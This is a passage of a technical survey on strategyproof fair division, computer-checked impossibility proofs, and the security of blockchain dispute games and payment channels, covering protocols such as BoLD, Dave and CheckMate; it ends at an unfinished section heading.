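Cake cutting usually involves no payments, so VCG does not apply. In the earlier example, Bob values a centimetre of chocolate cake three times as much as a centimetre of plain, and Alice values both equally. Suppose a protocol asks both agents for their valuations, halves each stretch where both reported valuations are constant, and always gives Bob the left half. If Bob is honest, the stretches are the 4 cm of chocolate and the 6 cm of plain cake, and he gets exactly half the cake by value. If he claims to value everything equally, there is only one stretch, and he gets the left 5 cm, which is worth 72% of the cake to him.

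Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia asked whether any deterministic mechanism could be both truthful and fair. Tao proved that none can. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, show that no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional, even if

- there are only two agents,
- each agent's valuation is piecewise constant, meaning that the cake splits into finitely many stretches of constant value per centimetre,
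- both agents value every part of the cake, and
- the mechanism may throw cake away.

The proof assumes that such a mechanism exists and examines what it does in six cases. The table lists each agent's value per unit of length in each quarter of the cake, with 0 standing for a tiny positive number. In cases 4 and 6, Alice values the third quarter slightly more than the second and fourth.

| Case | Alice's values | Bob's values | Alice must get | Bob must get |
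|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | quarters 1 and 2 | quarters 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | quarters 1 and 2 | quarters 3 and 4 |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | quarters 1 and 3 | quarters 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | quarters 1 and 3 | quarters 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | quarters 1 and 2 | quarters 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | no division works | no division works |

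In case 1, proportionality gives each agent half the length, and we can call Alice's half the left one. In case 2, Alice still needs half the length. Bob could get the right half by reporting his case 1 values, so he must also get all of it when he reports honestly.

In case 3, Alice cannot get more than half the length, because otherwise she would report these values in case 2. Since both agents also need their fair shares, each must get half of the left side and half of the right. We can label the quarters so that Alice gets the first and third. In case 4, the same limit on length applies. Alice could get those two quarters, which are her favourites, by reporting her case 3 values, so she must get exactly those. In case 5, Alice needs half the length, and Bob could get the right half by reporting his case 2 values, so he gets it.

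In case 6, Alice could report equal values and get the left half, as in case 5, so she must get nearly all of the first quarter when she reports honestly. Bob values three of the quarters and needs half of their total, or one and a half quarters. He can get only about one quarter's worth from the right half, because otherwise he would gain by reporting these values in case 4. He therefore needs about half of the first quarter, which is impossible if Alice gets nearly all of it.

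Lowering the standard of fairness slightly does not make it compatible with truthfulness. Bu and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of two agents even 97.41% of a fair share. Whether a truthful mechanism can guarantee some smaller percentage is an open question. Menon and Larson (2017) proved in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* that none can guarantee any positive percentage if each agent must get a single unbroken piece.

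Truthful and envy-free mechanisms exist for simpler preferences. Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia found one for piecewise-uniform valuations, where an agent wants some parts of the cake equally and the rest not at all. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) describes a version for two agents that also works for dividing a chore.

Another mechanism works if every agent's value per centimetre never falls from left to right. With two agents, Alice reports the points where her value changes. She gets the left half of each stretch between those points, and Bob gets the right half. Alice gets exactly half by her own valuation. If she lies, she still gets the left halves of some set of stretches, which are worth at most half to her because her value never falls. Bob's report has no effect, and he gets at least half by his own valuation because he values the right halves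 at least as much as the left ones. However, the division ignores most of what the agents want. Bu and colleagues prove that, even with such preferences, no truthful mechanism can guarantee each agent a positive fraction of a fair share and also leave no way to help one agent without hurting another.

### Why a verified protocol can still be gamed

Tao's theorem concerns mechanisms that receive complete valuations. Brânzei and Miltersen proved a more restrictive result for deterministic protocols that use Robertson and Webb's cut and evaluation queries. If every agent values every part of the cake, any strategyproof protocol of this kind is a dictatorship for two agents and leaves at least one agent with nothing for three or more.

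The envy-free protocols that researchers have checked with Slice use such queries, and so does Aziz's protocol, which they have checked in Lean. An envy-free division of the whole cake gives each of the n agents at least 1/n by its own valuation, so none of these protocols can be strategyproof. For each protocol, there are preferences under which some agent gains by answering falsely.

The fairness proofs still hold, because they cover only the valuations that the agents' answers describe. An honest agent envies no one even if all the others lie, but it can lose whatever it would have received above its guaranteed share, as Bob did when Alice cut dishonestly.

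Randomization allows envy-freeness together with a weaker form of truthfulness, in which lying cannot raise the value an agent gets on average. Mossel and Tamuz proposed a mechanism that uses the reported valuations to divide the cake into n pieces, all worth the same to each agent, and hands them out at random. Honest agents envy nobody, whichever piece they get. A lie can change the pieces, but a randomly chosen piece is still worth 1/n of the cake on average. In the chocolate example, Bob's lie would get him either the left 5 cm, worth 72%, or the right 5 cm, worth 28%, which averages to the same 50% he would get by being honest.

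The drawback is that honest agents get exactly 1/n, so nobody benefits from differences in taste. Honesty is the best strategy only for agents that care about their average outcome. Bu and colleagues also point out that agents may distrust the source of the randomness.

The same approach helps with indivisible goods. A common standard for these is the maximin share, the most an agent could guarantee itself by dividing the goods into n bundles, one per agent, and receiving the worst one. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of randomized truthfulness. If honesty must be best even for an agent that knows the random draws, the mechanism is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms, and the impossibility results for those still apply. If honesty need only be best on average, better guarantees are possible. One mechanism guarantees every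 agent a fraction 1/(H + 2) of a related fair share, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). This fraction is about 21% for ten agents and shrinks as n grows. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) guarantees a fixed fraction of the maximin share for any number of agents.

### Impossibility proofs by solver

Researchers have used computers to prove several impossibility theorems that people had conjectured but could not prove by hand. One concerns voting rules that return a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) proved in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* that no such rule can be efficient and strategyproof while treating all agents alike and all outcomes alike, if there are at least four agents and four outcomes and agents may rank outcomes as equal.

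The theorem uses weak versions of strategyproofness and efficiency. Suppose Alice prefers a to b and b to c. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c is better for her than equal chances of all three, no matter how strong those preferences are. Whether it is better than getting b for certain depends on how much she likes b compared with a and c. The rule counts as manipulable only if an agent can lie and get a lottery that is better than the one it would get by telling the truth, under every set of utilities that fits its true ranking. A lottery is inefficient only if another is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, under all such utilities.

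Random serial dictatorship satisfies every requirement except efficiency. It puts the agents in a random order, and each in turn narrows the choice to its favourites among the outcomes that remain. Consider these preferences:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a or c | b or d | |
| Bob | b or d | a or c | |
| Carol | a or d | b | c |
| Dave | b or c | a | d |

The rule selects a and b with probability 7/24 each, and c and d with probability 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b would be better, because all four agents would still have a one-half chance of getting a first choice, but Carol would no longer risk c and Dave would no longer risk d.

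The proof that no other rule does better begins by turning the smallest case, with four agents and four outcomes, into a formula. This case has 31,640,625 possible combinations of rankings. Since the rule must treat all agents alike and all outcomes alike, combinations that differ only in names can count as one, which leaves 60,865. For each of these, the formula has four unknown probabilities, one per outcome, that add up to 1. It also requires that no agent can get a better lottery by lying and that no lottery is inefficient.

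The full formula was too large for the solvers, so the researchers started from the preferences in the table and added only the combinations that a sequence of four small changes could reach. The conditions were still compatible after three changes, but after four the solver returned "unsatisfiable" within minutes. The full formula includes every condition in this smaller one, so it is unsatisfiable too.

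The result extends to larger cases. Suppose a suitable rule existed for six agents and five outcomes. One could use it for four agents and four outcomes by adding two agents who are indifferent between all outcomes and a fifth outcome that the original four agents all like least. An efficient rule would never choose the added outcome, so this would give a suitable rule for four agents and four outcomes, which the solver has ruled out.

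The proof at this stage depended on the solver and on the program that wrote the formula. The researchers used z3 to extract a minimal contradictory set of 94 conditions about 47 combinations of rankings, and three other solvers confirmed the contradiction. They then turned this set into a proof of about 400 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That proof starts from the definitions of the properties and includes the extension to larger cases, so it does not depend on z3 or the program that wrote the formula. Brandl and colleagues left open whether the theorem still holds for rules that may favour some outcomes.

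*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that the extension step can be the weak point. It studies rules that combine several rankings into one, as a hiring committee might. Each voter prefers results that reverse fewer pairs of candidates from its own ranking. The paper proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and respect every comparison on which they all agree. This holds for five or more candidates and an even number of voters, and for four candidates if the number of voters is a multiple of four.

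For two voters and five candidates, the formula had 227,880 unknowns and over 59 million conditions, and solvers refuted it in less than a minute. The proof adds candidates by placing them at the bottom of every ballot, and adds voters by copying each existing voter the same number of times, which yields only even numbers of voters. There may be no general way to extend it to odd numbers, because the solver found suitable rules for four candidates with three or five voters. A human-readable version of the solver's proof takes more than 20 pages and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Isabelle has checked the whole theorem.

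### Limiting the gains from lying

If some lies must benefit the voters who tell them, a designer can try to limit the benefit. Lederer measures it by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a voter can, by lying, increase the number of pairs that the result orders as the voter does. The best-known method, the Kemeny rule, chooses the ranking with the fewest total disagreements. With ten candidates, its ratio is between 35 and 45. A rule that sorts candidates by the worst position anyone gives them has a ratio of 8, which is still large. The ratio is infinite for any rule that gives points for each position, because a voter who would get no pair in the desired order by voting honestly can sometimes get at least one by lying.

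When two agents divide a cake by cut-and-choose, the cutter can gain almost half the cake by lying. Menon and Larson modified another classic procedure so that with two agents no lie gains more than a quarter of the cake, while honest agents still get a fair share. They also found that a deterministic mechanism for two agents can't rule out gains from lying if it is proportional and never gives a piece to an agent who doesn't want it when the other does. Under any such mechanism, a lie can gain about a sixth of the cake or more for some preferences.

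A designer can also try to make profitable lies hard to recognize. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, call a profitable lie obvious if its best case beats the best case of honesty, or its worst case beats the worst case of honesty. Cut-and-choose allows an obvious lie. If Alice cuts honestly, she gets exactly half by her own valuation whatever Bob does, but one dishonest cut could give her as much as 69%.

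In a procedure called leftmost leaves, no lie can improve an agent's worst or best possible outcome. With two agents, both mark their halfway points at the same time. The agent whose mark is further left gets everything up to that mark, and the other gets the rest. An honest agent gets at least half, and almost everything if the other's mark is close to the left end. Ortega and Segal-Halevi report that people manipulate this procedure less often in practice than other proportional ones.

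The older moving-knife procedure gives honest agents the same pieces but fails the test. A knife moves from left to right until an agent calls stop and takes the piece to its left. When the knife reaches Alice's halfway point, she knows that calling stop will give her exactly half and she might get more by waiting. In leftmost leaves, she must make her mark before she knows anything about Bob's.

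An agent who knows another agent's report can still profit by lying. If Alice values all parts of the cake equally and knows that Bob will mark 8 cm, she can mark 7.9 cm and get 79% instead of 50%. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures this risk by the smallest number of other agents whose reports an agent must know to find a lie that sometimes helps and never hurts. A fully truthful mechanism, for which no such number exists, scores n. Tao's theorem limits the score to at most n − 1 for envy-free cake cutting. It is an open question whether a proportional procedure that gives everyone an unbroken piece can reach even 2.

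## Can one honest party win against an attacker with many identities?

A protocol that works against one dishonest party can fail if that party poses as many. Opening an account on a blockchain costs almost nothing, so an attacker can act through thousands of Sybil identities, accounts that look independent but belong to one party. Optimistic rollups have to withstand such attackers, and the three largest secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

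A rollup carries out transactions away from a main blockchain, usually Ethereum, and then posts the result there. Ethereum is too slow to repeat the work, so it accepts a posted result unless someone challenges it within about a week. If two parties post different results, they defend them in a dispute game, refereed by a program on Ethereum that can check only a single step of the computation. If a false claim won, the attacker could use it to withdraw other people's money.

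### Narrowing a trillion steps to one

Suppose the computation has 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion. Bob posts a false final state, and Alice, who has run the computation herself, challenges him. They agree on the starting state. Bob must post the state he claims the computation reached halfway. If that state is correct, Alice picks the second half, and if it is wrong, she picks the first, so the half she picks always starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 40 halvings a single step remains. Bob must prove that step to the referee, but he can't, because it leads from a correct state to a wrong one.

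If Bob's claim were true, he would post the true halfway states. Both halves would then be true, so he could prove the last step whichever half Alice picked each time. An honest player therefore wins in either role. The number of disputed steps is a ranking function: it falls every round, so the game ends as long as both players keep moving. Splitting the dispute into 16 parts at a time instead of two would cut the 40 rounds to 10.

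A full state is too large to post, so the players post its hash, a short fingerprint. The argument therefore assumes that nobody can find two different states with the same hash.

### Deposits and clocks

Each party puts down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs, which pays the winner's costs and discourages false claims. Each party also has a clock that runs only during its turn, as in chess. A party whose clock runs out loses, so Bob cannot keep the game going by refusing to answer.

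The clocks have to allow for censorship, because an attacker may be able to keep Alice's moves off the main chain for a while. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, assume that the attacker can block moves whenever it likes, but only up to a total time of C_max, its censorship budget. For Ethereum, they put C_max at about a week, which they consider conservative. Each clock must start with at least C_max plus the few hours Alice needs for her moves. This starting time is the challenge period, and a match can last two challenge periods if both clocks run down.

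### How extra identities buy time

In the protocol that the rollup Arbitrum introduced in 2020, each account defends its own claim. An account can post the true result and then lose on purpose by giving false halfway states, so an honest party cannot rely on other accounts that agree with it. It has to put down its own deposit and play its own matches.

If each account may play only one match at a time, an attacker with N accounts can delay the outcome. One account posts a false result and the other N − 1 post the true one. If the attacker can influence the order in which the main chain processes transactions, those N − 1 accounts can challenge the false claim before any honest party does, and each then loses as slowly as possible. Alice eventually gets her match and wins it, but only after about 2N challenge periods. With ten accounts and a challenge period of a week, the attack lasts about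 20 weeks and costs ten deposits, and another ten deposits would extend it by another 20 weeks.

Playing all the matches at once would end this delay but raise the cost. Five honest parties facing 1,000 attacking accounts would have to put down five deposits and play 5,000 matches. Arbitrum instead limited participation to a list of approved parties.

### How BoLD opposes every false claim at once

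BoLD, which Alvarez and colleagues designed as a replacement, requires each claim to cover the whole history of the computation instead of just its final state. A party hashes the state after every step, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. To split a claim in half, a party must supply two hashes that combine to give the original one. Finding a false pair would require breaking the hash function.

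An account that posts the true history therefore cannot misrepresent it later. Because the dispute is now between claims rather than accounts, one deposit on the true history is enough. Any honest party can make the next move to defend that history, and an attacker who backs it can only help defend it.

BoLD also replaces the players' clocks with timers on the claims and on the parts players split them into. A timer runs while its claim or part has no rival. Two parts are rivals if they cover the same steps and agree on everything before those steps, but disagree on the steps themselves. A claim's total is its own timer plus the smaller of its two halves' totals. The first full claim whose total reaches a threshold T wins.

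Suppose T is seven days, and Alice's claim stands unopposed for two days before the attacker posts a rival. Her timer stops at two days, and she splits her claim. If the attacker does nothing, both halves run unopposed and she wins five days later. If the attacker splits the false claim too, exactly one of her halves gets a rival, and she splits that half. This can continue down to a single step, which she proves. The referee treats a proved step as having unlimited time. A thousand false claims could force her to defend a thousand different steps, but she can defend them all at once, so the extra claims raise her costs without adding delay.

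### The theorem and its time limit

Let time be measured in blocks on the main chain. Let δ be the longest a move normally takes to go through, and let the computation have 2ᵏ steps. Alvarez and colleagues prove that if

T > C_max + (δ + 1)(k + 2),

then the honest claim wins no later than block

T + C_max + (δ + 1)(k + 2).

The proof follows any path from Alice's claim down through its parts. Until the timers on the path add up to T, every block does at least one of four things:

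- It adds one to the path's total time.
- It contains a move that lengthens the path, which can happen at most k + 2 times.
- It uses up some of the normal delay for a move, which can happen at most δ(k + 2) times.
- It uses up some of the censorship budget, which can happen at most C_max times.

By the final block in the theorem, every path through Alice's claim has therefore accumulated at least T. For any false claim, some path consists of parts that rival the parts on one of Alice's paths. At most one timer on these two paths can run in any block, so their combined total cannot exceed the number of blocks so far. Since Alice's path has at least T, the false path has at most C_max + (δ + 1)(k + 2), which is less than T, so the false claim cannot win.

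For example, Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 50,400 a week. If a move normally takes at most 25 blocks (five minutes) and k = 40, the term (δ + 1)(k + 2) is 1,092 blocks, or just under four hours. The dispute then ends within about 14 days and 7 hours, or 7 days and 7 hours if nobody censors moves. A cheaper version, in which the referee calculates the timers only on request, takes a few hours longer.

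The limit is thus about two challenge periods from the start of the dispute to the verdict, including any delay from censorship. Arbitrum's documentation also gives a maximum of 14 days, but that period starts when the claim is posted. It allows seven days for someone to challenge the claim and seven more to settle a last-minute challenge.

The theorem assumes that the main chain eventually processes every move correctly, that censorship stays within its budget, that the hash function is secure, and that nobody can prove a false step. It also assumes that at least one honest party takes part and can pay for all its moves.

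### What the defence costs

BoLD went live on Ethereum as Arbitrum's dispute protocol on 12 February 2025. It lets anyone with a deposit post and challenge claims on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup.

A dispute on Arbitrum could involve 2⁵⁵ steps, and hashing the state after each one would take too long. The deployed version therefore works at several levels of detail. With two levels, for example, the parties could first compare states at intervals of 2²⁵ steps, which takes 2³⁰ hashes, and then compare every state within the disputed interval, which takes another 2²⁵. The time limit stays at two challenge periods.

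But each level needs new deposits, and an attacker can force the honest side to spend a fixed fraction of what the attacker spends. For Arbitrum One's three levels, the documentation recommends deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency). At these sizes, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the honest side spends. The largest deposit reflects what a delay would cost users, which is about $3.3 million if $3.4 billion is held up for a week at 5% annual interest. Honest parties can pool their money for a deposit without having to trust one another, and they get the money back if they win.

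### Dave trades delay for a cheaper defence

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) object that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's money could exhaust it and win. Their protocol, Dave, also uses claims that cover the whole history, but limits how many false claims the honest side must fight at once.

With the recommended settings, Dave sorts the surviving claims into groups of four at the start of each 18-hour round. Every claim plays the other three in its group, so the honest side never has more than three matches at a time. Each side's clock allows about eight hours for censorship. A claim that fails to win its group is demoted, and Dave eliminates it after 21 demotions. Dave allows this many because the attacker may have blocked moves by the claim's defenders. Each demotion caused this way takes at least eight hours of censorship, so an attacker who can block moves for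 less than a week in total cannot cause 21.

Dave groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. Otherwise, the attacker could have half its claims lose to the other half on purpose, keep the winners free of demotions, and repeat this with the survivors.

For N claims, groups of G and a limit of K demotions, Nehab and colleagues prove that Dave needs fewer than

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N)

rounds. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of identities, but the proved limit is loose. For about a million claims with the recommended settings, it comes to 312 rounds, or 234 days. Nehab and colleagues give a much lower figure of 47 rounds, or 35 days. They obtained it by calculating the effect of one attacking strategy, which no other strategy beat in a computer search of cases with up to 4,096 claims and 12 demotions. They have not proved that this strategy is the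 worst in larger cases.

The table gives their comparison for an attack in which the attacker loses 3 million ether in deposits. It also gives the delay under a full week of censorship.

| Protocol | Honest side's initial deposit, in ether | Its other expenses, in ether | Delay without censorship | Delay with a week of censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks | about 7 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
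| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week | 2 weeks |

The honest side's expenses in Dave are low because it plays at most three matches in each of 47 rounds, at about 0.05 ether per match.

Victor Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, argues that the fair comparison is with one-level BoLD, because Dave relies on validity proofs, which would make one level practical for BoLD too. A validity proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct, and the main chain can check it with little work. Dave uses one for the last disputed step, so a step can contain many instructions and the parties have fewer states to hash.

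Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, also derives how the cost of one-level BoLD grows. An attacker with budget A can make A/B false claims if the deposit is B. If each costs P to defeat, the honest side needs up to

AP/B + B.

The total is smallest when B = √(AP), where it equals 2√(AP). With A = 3 million and P = 1.3 ether, that is about 4,000 ether. If the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, the honest side needs ten times as much money. In Dave, what the honest side needs grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget.

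In Dave, a single false claim causes a long delay even without censorship, because eliminating it takes 21 rounds of 18 hours each, or 15.75 days. Nehab and colleagues also propose a variant with ten-hour rounds, but they have not proved a limit on its delay. Shoup calculates that one false claim would make this variant run 1.75 days beyond the usual week. In BoLD, an attacker who cannot censor moves adds only a few hours.

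Delaying the withdrawal of a million ether by 1.75 days costs its owners about 240 ether in interest at 5% a year, far more than Dave's deposit of 3 ether. Shoup later estimated the harm at 1.4 ether for average withdrawals, but 24 ether if the attacker targets a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether. The right deposit therefore depends on which of these attacks the designer wants to deter.

Shoup suggests combining the dispute game with validity proofs, which avoids much of this trade-off. The honest side would play the dispute game when there were only a few false claims, but once there were about ten, it would produce a validity proof for the whole computation. By his estimate, the honest side would never need more than about 1.8 ether. Proving every result, whether disputed or not, would remove the week's wait but cost up to $14 million a year at April 2025 prices. The combination requires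 users to trust the validity-proof software, or to have a committee that can step in if it fails.

### Winning strategies checked in Lean

Alvarez and colleagues proved their theorems by hand, as did Nehab and colleagues. Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Lean 4 for a related set of games in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)*. To save money, some rollups post only the hash of each batch of transactions on the main chain and rely on a committee to supply the batch itself. If the committee withholds a batch, nobody else can compute the correct result or challenge a false one.

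Capretto and colleagues designed games in which anyone can challenge a batch as invalid or unavailable. In about 5,000 lines of Lean, they wrote strategies for the honest player and proved that these win every game against a dishonest opponent. The strategies are executable programs, so an honest party can run the code that the proof covers. One honest party is enough to keep out bad batches, even if the entire committee is dishonest.

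The proofs cover games about a few fixed algorithms, which Capretto and colleagues could divide into large, well-defined blocks. They knew of no formal proof for a rollup's main dispute game, which has to handle any program its users write, and they expected such a proof to be much harder. Their games also cannot expose a committee that supplies only valid batches but ignores some users' transactions.

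They assume that the honest party can pay the main chain's fees, that the hash function is secure, and that the main chain eventually processes every transaction correctly. The last assumption may be too weak for a game with deadlines, because the chain could process a move after its deadline has passed.

### What it costs to block a move

The referee cannot tell whether Alice has stopped playing or someone is blocking her moves. If an attacker can block them for long enough, she loses even though her claim is true. The security of every deadline therefore depends on the limit on censorship, which is estimated rather than proved. An attacker who controlled enough of the money staked on Ethereum could decide which blocks the chain accepts. Rollup designers allow a week because they expect Ethereum's users to notice such an attack and split off a new version of the chain within that time.

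An attacker could also bribe the validators who assemble the blocks. Berger and colleagues model this as a series of auctions. In each block, Alice offers a fee for including her move, and Bob, who sees her offer, can pay the validator at least as much to leave it out. Only the winner of each auction pays. Alice has to get m moves into L blocks. If her budget is D and Bob's is A, he can be sure of winning exactly when

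A ≥ D × (L − m + 1)/m.

Alice's best plan is to offer D/m for every move. To stop her, Bob has to win L − m + 1 auctions at that price or more. If he can afford that, he matches every offer of up to D/m and lets her win with higher offers, so she runs out of money before she has made all m moves.

For BoLD, Berger and colleagues assume a challenge period of 50,000 blocks, 60 moves, and an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what he could steal with a false claim on Arbitrum. Alice needs about $12 million. She offers $200,000 per move, and Bob has to match that in each of 49,941 blocks. If the challenge period were one day, she would need about $84 million by the same formula.

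Two features of Ethereum could help Alice. About 2% of validators use default software that fills each block with the transactions that pay the highest fees. To keep Alice's move out of such a block, Bob has to fill it with better-paid transactions, which costs about 60 times her fee. This lowers the budget she needs to $5.6 million. If about 20 validators could each add her move to a block, Bob would have to bribe all of them, and a budget of less than $1 million would almost certainly be enough for Alice.

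These estimates assume that each validator cares only about its income from the current block. They also leave out Ethereum's base fee, which rises quickly when blocks stay full and would make it expensive for Bob to keep filling them. But the model covers only one challenge. BoLD lets an attacker start several at once, each with its own deposit, and this could increase the number of moves Alice has to make.

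*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) describes a protocol for settling disputes over transfers between Bitcoin and other chains. The honest side uses its winnings from each round to pay for more matches in the next, so it needs only a fixed amount of money at the start. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of challengers. Each move has its own deadline, rather than each player having a chess clock. The paper explicitly assumes that these deadlines are long enough that blocking a move until its deadline passes would cost the attacker more than they could gain.

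## Does honesty pay when others collude or bribe?

Even if an honest party can always win a dispute game, someone must still find it worthwhile to play honestly. Proofs that an agent cannot gain by lying, such as the one for the second-price auction, apply to one agent acting alone. Agents can also act in groups, bribe one another, or accept a loss to harm someone else.

Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *CheckMate*, describe a program that tests whether following a protocol is the rational choice. Its input is a game tree and an honest course of play, which is the path through the tree that the designer intends. The payoffs can be symbols instead of numbers, so a single analysis can cover every possible account balance. CheckMate tests three properties:

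- **Weak immunity:** an honest player never ends up with a negative payoff, whatever the others do.
- **Collusion resilience:** no group that leaves out at least one player can increase its total payoff by departing from the honest course.
- **Practicality:** the honest move is a best choice at every step, given that everyone will act selfishly from then on.

Weak immunity protects against attackers who want to do harm even at their own expense, while collusion resilience and practicality protect against those who want to profit.

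### Closing a payment channel

Lightning is a network for fast Bitcoin payments. Two people who often pay each other can lock money in a shared account, called a channel, and sign a new record of their balances after each payment. They use the Bitcoin blockchain only to open and close the channel. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) describes how either party can close the channel alone by posting the latest balances, but must then wait before receiving any money. If the posted balances are out of date, the other party can prove it during the waiting period and take everything in the channel.

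Suppose Alice's balance is 6 and Bob's is 4, but an older record gives Alice 2 more. Bob must pay a fee of 1 to prove that a record is old. The table shows the outcomes in Brugger and colleagues' simplified model, with payoffs measured against the latest balances. The benefit of having closed the channel is α and the inconvenience of waiting is ε, both smaller than any sum of money.

| Course of play | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
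|---|---|---|
| Alice closes alone, with the latest balances | α − ε | α |
| Alice proposes closing together and Bob signs | α | α |
| Alice proposes closing together and Bob ignores her | −6 | −4 |
| Alice posts the old balances and Bob ignores it | 2 + α − ε | −2 + α |
| Alice posts the old balances and Bob proves it | −6 | 5 + α |

Suppose the honest course is for Alice and Bob to close jointly. This is practical, because Bob does better by signing than by ignoring Alice, and she cannot do better by closing alone or cheating. It is also collusion resilient. But it fails weak immunity, because Bob can lock up Alice's 6 by ignoring her if he is willing to lose his own 4.

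CheckMate finds this attack with an SMT solver. The solver's formula has a true-or-false variable for each possible move. It requires exactly one move at each point in the tree, and that move must be the honest one along the honest course. For weak immunity, it also requires each player's payoff to be at least zero in every outcome consistent with that player's chosen moves. If Alice's balance is a, her honest proposal leads to the requirement −a ≥ 0, which is false for every positive balance.

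Suppose now that the honest course is for Alice to close alone. This is weakly immune if α is at least ε and Alice's balance is at least the fee. Her balance must cover the fee because Bob has to pay the fee to punish her. If she had only 0.5 left in the channel and posted the old balances, Bob would lose 2 by ignoring this and 0.5 by proving the balances were old. Closing alone is not practical, however, because Alice would rather propose closing together, and Bob would sign.

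Closing alone is also collusion resilient, but only if Bob would refuse to sign, since otherwise Alice would gain by proposing to close together. Weak immunity requires that Bob would sign, because he would lose 4 by refusing. Brugger and colleagues' definition allows a different strategy for each property, so a course of play can pass all the tests even though no single strategy protects a player against every kind of attack.

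The simplified tree ends if Bob ignores Alice's proposal, but in Lightning she could still close the channel alone. In the full model, which has 221 nodes and about 16 trillion combinations of strategies, closing the channel together passes all three tests.

### A coalition that steals a fee

Lightning can also route a payment through people who share channels. Suppose Alice pays Bob 100 through Carol, Dave and Erin, who each charge 1. Bob creates a secret number. Alice locks 103 that Carol can claim by presenting the number, Carol locks 102 for Dave, Dave locks 101 for Erin, and Erin locks 100 for Bob. Bob claims his 100, which reveals the number to Erin. She uses it to claim 101 from Dave, who then claims 102 from Carol, who claims 103 from Alice.

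In the wormhole attack, Erin gives the number directly to Carol instead of using it to claim money from Dave. Carol collects 103 from Alice, and Erin has paid 100 to Bob, so together they earn 3 instead of 2. Dave never learns the number, so he gets his locked money back after a delay but earns no fee. Each person's claim is valid, so checking the cryptography alone would not reveal a problem. CheckMate finds the attack because the payment is not collusion resilient.

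The program can also calculate the weakest condition on the amounts under which a protocol is secure. For a five-player model of this phase, no such condition exists, so the designers have to change the protocol itself. Rain and colleagues describe one variant, Fulgor, that prevents the attack.

### How large the games can be

Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, rewrote the program and measured how long it took to test each game.

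| Game | Players | Nodes | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a channel | 2 | 221 | 9.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Routing a payment | 3 | 21,688 | 4 min 3 s | 6.8 s |
| Claiming the locked money | 5 | 36,113 | 7 min 59 s | 10.9 s |
| Tic-tac-toe without symmetric duplicates | 2 | 58,748 | 4 min 15 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Tic-tac-toe with many duplicates | 2 | 549,946 | over an hour | over an hour |

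These versions turn the whole tree into one formula. *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses parts of the tree and combines the results. It applies this method to a four-player routing model with over 100 million nodes.

A simple "secure" or "insecure" for each part is not enough. The part of the channel game that follows Alice's proposal is not weakly immune, because Bob may ignore her. But that does her no harm if she honestly closes alone, since she never enters that part. The program therefore records which players are safe in each part. To test weak immunity for Alice, it works up from the outcomes:

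- An outcome is safe if her payoff is at least zero.
- A point where someone else moves is safe if every branch is safe.
- A point on the honest course where she moves is safe if the honest branch is safe.
- Any other point where she moves is safe if at least one branch is safe.

To check collusion resilience, the program records which groups cannot gain in each part. To check practicality, it has to record all the payoffs that selfish play could lead to, which can make the new method slower. Testing whether closing a channel together is practical took 2.1 seconds with the new method and 0.3 seconds with a single formula.

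All versions assume that players see every earlier move, and someone has to build the tree by hand. A coalition can include only the players in the tree, and the channel model leaves out the miners who add transactions to the blockchain. The model therefore doesn't cover bribery of miners, though Alice could post the old balances and pay miners to keep Bob's proof out until the waiting period ends.

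*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) adds miners to the analysis. Some are "myopic", meaning they always take the best fees available now and ignore bribes that pay off later. If myopic miners have 2% of Bitcoin's computing power, a waiting period of 144 blocks (about a day) resists any bribe below 36 times the fee on the blocked transaction. That is enough in the example, where Alice could keep at most 8 by cheating and Bob's fee is 1, but it might not be enough for a channel worth hundreds of times the fee.

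### Paying people to challenge false claims

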